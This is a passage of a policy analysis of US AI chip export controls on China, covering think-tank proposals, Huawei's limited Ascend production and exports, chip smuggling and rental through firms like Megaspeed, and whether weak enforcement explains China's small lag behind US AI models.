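CNAS supported controls but was in some ways close to Finkle. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), filed on the same day as Anthropic's comment, endorsed the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause would encourage stockpiling. Its researchers would have kept cap-like limits for countries that might overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But they also wanted small orders to keep flowing easily, so that American technology would underpin AI around the world, and asked Washington to promote American compute to its partners.

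Egan developed the same idea in July 2025, after the rule was dropped. She proposed keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners with less powerful systems. She also warned that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains, much as Finkle had said about caps. By July, the Trump administration had agreed to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed over three years. Egan supported the partnership as long as it included safeguards to stop the Emirates from overtaking America in compute.

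The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, focused on enforcement in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*. It proposed that the United States steer where American compute goes, set strict import limits for countries, including allies, that don't uphold US controls, and protect the weights of important models stored abroad, because a rival that stole them wouldn't need the compute to train its own. IAPS also cautioned that overly broad rules can hurt legitimate trade.

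### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia's best argument for selling to China is that developers who learn its software will find it hard to leave. Egan answered this argument in *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published by Just Security in September 2025. She accepts that CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, makes switching expensive, but she compares a chip to a generator. Once a customer owns a generator, the manufacturer can't control what it powers, and the customer can add other generators or replace it. A utility company has far more leverage because it can cut off the supply.

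Her main evidence is that the American developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind started on Nvidia chips and later moved most of their training to other chips, without any government telling them to. Chinese developers have more reason to switch because Beijing is pressuring them. This evidence is a bit weaker than she suggests, because Anthropic and Google had plenty of good alternative chips and Chinese companies do not. A shortage of Chinese chips could keep them buying from Nvidia for years, even if the software were no obstacle.

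China's behaviour since then mostly supports her. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says officials reportedly told AI labs to run their models on Chinese chips while considering H200s for advanced research. Online commentators in China described the H200 offer as an attempt to restore dependence on US chips, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, though Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the chips anyway. These buyers know the chips could make them dependent and plan to stop relying on them before that happens.

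Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* objects that refusing to sell chips makes China invest more in its own AI. Supporters of the controls reply that China would do so anyway, since its drive for self-sufficiency began before them. Egan would rather the United States rent out computing power or sell access to its models than sell chips. Both bring in money, and an American company can end either arrangement but can't take back a chip it has sold.

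### The safety argument

Most of the supporters' case is about national power. Anthropic also discusses danger, mainly from misuse. Its tests found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on some steps towards a biological weapon, though it still made critical errors. From this, Anthropic concludes that such systems must not reach America's adversaries.

In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues mostly on the White House's own terms. But he adds that if chip sales let China catch up, somebody will build AI more capable than humans "in extreme haste and recklessness no matter who does it". He also expects parity to weaken America's position if it ever needs to negotiate an AI deal with China. His argument only works if a lead makes the leader more careful. American companies race each other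 as well as China, so a larger lead would result in more caution only if they, or their government, chose to use it that way. In its comment, Anthropic asks Washington to widen the lead but doesn't propose using any of it to slow down.

A reader commented on the post that cutting China off could itself be dangerous because a trade war might turn into a military one, as the reader believed had happened with Japan after the American oil embargo. This is a serious worry for anyone concerned mainly with catastrophe, and Mowshowitz does not address it in his case for keeping the chips.

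Chips could also help governments monitor AI, because they are easier to track than software. IAPS recommends location verification, which lets authorities check where a chip is after its sale, and CNAS notes that Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that starts to make this possible. Location verification would help expose a chip moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but it would not reveal who was using the chip over the internet. CNAS thinks the January rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to report their own remote customers to Washington, even when the Chinese government doesn't want them to.

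## What the evidence says about Huawei and Chinese AI progress

Finkle warned that limits on American chips would push buyers towards "alternative technologies", which in practice mostly means Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. That can only happen if buyers cut off from American chips want Ascend chips and Huawei can make enough of them. Chinese companies do want them, partly because their government leaves them little choice, but Huawei can't make nearly enough.

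### Nvidia's losses in China

Huang blames the controls for the collapse of Nvidia's business in China. In May 2025 he put the company's market share there at 50 percent, down from about 95 percent four years earlier, and by October 2025 he put it at zero. Sales then recovered somewhat, to $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

Huawei has taken much of the business Nvidia lost. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's expected 2026 chip revenue at about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei executive Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei admitted that data on Nvidia's share is hard to collect. The claim is plausible, since $12 billion a year averages $3 billion a quarter.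 But neither company's sales figures for China include the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in.

Washington is only partly responsible for this. While Beijing was reportedly keeping H200s out, it restricted that part of Nvidia's business more than BIS did. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had called China's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", probably meant to win access to better chips. What happened next counts against that reading, because Washington offered the better chip and Beijing still held back. (It may have been waiting for Blackwells.)

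Huang's side got its strongest evidence in December 2026. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips because the November rule threatens their access to rented chips abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may now move as much as half of that budget to Chinese suppliers, of which Huawei is the largest. Alibaba had planned to spend even more overseas and will put more money into T-Head, its own chip unit. So an American restriction may well send billions to Nvidia's Chinese rivals, much as Huang predicted. The three companies are still deciding the amounts because they don't know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

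The money may not buy them much computing power, though. AsiaOne's sources said Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, and the sources expect total AI investment by China's cloud companies to slow. If Huawei could replace Nvidia, these companies would have less reason to cut back.

### How much Huawei can make

CFR estimated the shortfall from the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. Its median forecast for Huawei already started at the top of the public estimates, and its high forecast doubled that.

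| CFR's estimates | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, median forecast | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei AI chips, high forecast | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia AI chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high forecast | 5% | 4% | 2% |

On the high forecast, Huawei would make almost a third as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 but provide only 4 percent as much computing power, because each chip is much less powerful. CFR found that the best American chip of late 2025 had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and it expects the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Official ratings probably overstate how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only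 60 percent as well.

CFR openly favours the controls, but the news from 2026 mostly fits its forecast. Huawei raised the price of its newer Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Both of CFR's forecasts had Huawei's chip output rising by 150 percent in 2026, but its chip revenue was on course to rise by only 60 percent. If Huawei made 400,000 chips in 2025 and its average price stayed the same, $12 billion in revenue would mean about 640,000 chips in 2026, instead of the million that 150 percent growth would give. This is only a rough check, since a cheaper mix of chips would raise the number and higher prices would lower it.

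Huawei's output is low largely because of a different set of controls. American and allied limits on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Memory is also scarce. CFR cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies (the silicon pieces at the heart of a chip) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the high-speed memory that Washington had placed under export controls in December 2024. Huawei now designs its own memory for the 950 series but has said little about how much it can produce.

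This is a problem for Finkle's argument. He attacked limits on the sale of finished chips, but Huawei is held back mainly by limits on chipmaking tools and memory. As long as those limits work, blocking an Nvidia sale does not give Huawei more chips to sell.

It does let Huawei charge more, and over several years the extra profit could pay for better chips. Huawei plans to sell its next generation, the Ascend 960, in 2027, and aims to double computing power with each generation. It is also preparing to link as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster. The Straits Times reports that Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks such designs are narrowing "the effective gap" with Nvidia. Linking more chips makes up for weak ones, but it also uses them up faster. CFR calculated that even under CFR's high forecast, Huawei could build only about 600 of its 8,192-chip SuperPod systems by 2027.

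### Huawei's sales abroad

Finkle was mainly defending sales to the rest of the world, where Huawei has sold hardly any AI chips. According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), by August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to export them without completing a deal. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but these were its second-best model because it couldn't make enough 910Cs.

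Huawei's most serious known attempt to export its AI chips was in Egypt, where it offered to build government data centres with 2,008 Ascend chips, about as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. In September, after a visit by China's president, Egypt announced its first large AI data centre, a $1 billion project using Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Lee gives its size as 200 megawatts, though Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, puts the initial capacity at 20 megawatts. The Nvidia project may not be the one Huawei bid on, so Huawei has not necessarily lost. Still, Washington countered Huawei by offering American chips, roughly as Finkle would have recommended.

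Malaysia may become Huawei's first big foreign customer. In September it was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). It hopes the project will give it more control over its data. Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. It was considering the 910C, even though Washington had warned that using that chip anywhere could break American rules. But Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, reported that nobody had signed anything. Washington wasn't enforcing a cap on Malaysia at the time, so a cap cannot have pushed Malaysia towards Huawei, although fear of a future one might have.

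Elsewhere Huawei has been more tentative. The president of its Latin American cloud business told Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, that the company was studying whether to use its newest chips there, but he gave no timeline. As of December 2025, CFR had found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. It also calculated that the 35,000 GB300s the United States planned to sell to the Emirates in 2025 had half the computing power of all the chips Huawei would make that year, even on the high forecast. Huawei can't fill Tencent's orders, so it is unlikely to supply much of the world soon. It could still fulfil a few small, prominent deals, and Beijing is backing a campaign to win them.

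The chip shortage that CNAS described in 2026 also makes it hard to find sales that Nvidia has lost for good, since other buyers take the chips. But Nvidia does lose developers. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, and its programmers will have to write software for those chips. Huang's argument about developers therefore holds despite the shortage, and his argument about revenue would become stronger again if supply caught up with demand.

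### Have the limits slowed Chinese AI?

The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to China Money Network, but American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimated that the lead was three to six months before the November restrictions took effect and expected it to grow to nine. These are a commentator's estimates, not test results, but they fit the roughly four months between the releases of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

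Chinese developers say that a lack of chips is holding them back. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to CFR. AsiaOne reports that since the November rule, Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI has warned that losing rented chips abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Developers with late models have an obvious reason to blame Washington, but Wu had little to gain from telling investors that Alibaba might build less.

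Moonshot's warning allows a rough estimate of the delay. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. So even if each new model is as close to the American frontier on its release day as before, the average gap grows by three months, which would turn Parekh's three to six months into six to nine.

The small size of the original gap is harder to explain. Efficiency gains explain part of it, but American developers benefit from the same gains. Egan cites a rate of progress that halves the necessary compute every eight months, and IFP cites an estimate that China has roughly a fifth of America's compute. Together, these figures imply that China should be about 18 months behind, but Chinese models have been much closer than that. The calculation is crude because national totals reveal little about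 how much compute one developer puts into one model, but it suggests that Chinese developers had other help.

Some of that help was distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled Nvidia chips and rented Nvidia chips as three American sources that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. Limits on chip sales don't directly prevent distillation. Distillation also helps a follower more than a leader, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. If it explains much of why the gap is narrow, the narrow gap is weak evidence that China is about to overtake the United States.

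### Smuggled chips and rented chips

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to put much trust in the median. But if it is about right, the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was about 70 percent of the 200,000 that the US Commerce Department expected Chinese factories to make in 2025. According to The Straits Times, smugglers were still bringing Nvidia's most advanced chips into China as of September 2026, though only in "modest quantities".

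Renting chips abroad was generally legal until the November rule, and AsiaOne calls it a "crucial workaround" for companies building the most advanced models. Rented chips never entered China, so they don't belong in a smuggling estimate.

The Megaspeed case is easy to misread because it involves both remote access and the alleged diversion of chips. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed sold remote access to Chinese customers (Faisal, *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*, 2026). It is also accused of diverting chips into China itself, which it denies.

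The Megaspeed records that The Wall Street Journal reported on in November 2026 show planned shipments, but they do not prove that the chips arrived. Whether they did greatly affects estimates of smuggling. If the alleged $7.5 billion was all spent on chips at about $50,000 each, it would have bought 150,000, more than CNAS's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China in 2024.

Other evidence has come out since, none of it conclusive. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether anyone re-exported the chips that Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, but that alone does not show Megaspeed supplied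 them. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several of its units on a trade blacklist, which is a government decision rather than a court verdict.

The blacklisting prompted DayOne, a data-centre company, to drop Speedmatrix as a tenant, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts from DayOne. ByteDance was due to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, about 35 times as much, which was legal at the time. The suspicion has also hurt ordinary business. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported that by 13 November, before the new rule took effect, banks had paused about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres.

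### Did the controls fail, or did nobody enforce them?

China has made its progress since 2022 under controls with large gaps. Even some of Huawei's success came through one of these gaps, because TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, according to CFR. Opponents can conclude from this record that the controls don't work, and supporters can conclude that Washington never properly enforced them. Either view would explain why Chinese models stayed close to American ones, but the first favors selling more chips and the second favors closing the gaps.

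The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If the controls fail even when Washington enforces them, Chinese developers should find other sources of compute and stay within a few months of the frontier. If weak enforcement was the problem, they should fall further behind. Z.AI's delay and the cuts that Tencent and Alibaba are considering point to the second, but these are warnings and plans from the first weeks of a new rule.

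Even a clear result in 2027 would be hard to interpret. Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation in the same month, as Parekh notes, so no one could tell from a wider gap which of the three had mattered most. The result also would not settle Huang's longer-term argument, because the money now going to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will take years to produce better chips, if it ever does. Industry executives and analysts told AsiaOne that there was no guarantee Chinese chips would catch up with Nvidia's.
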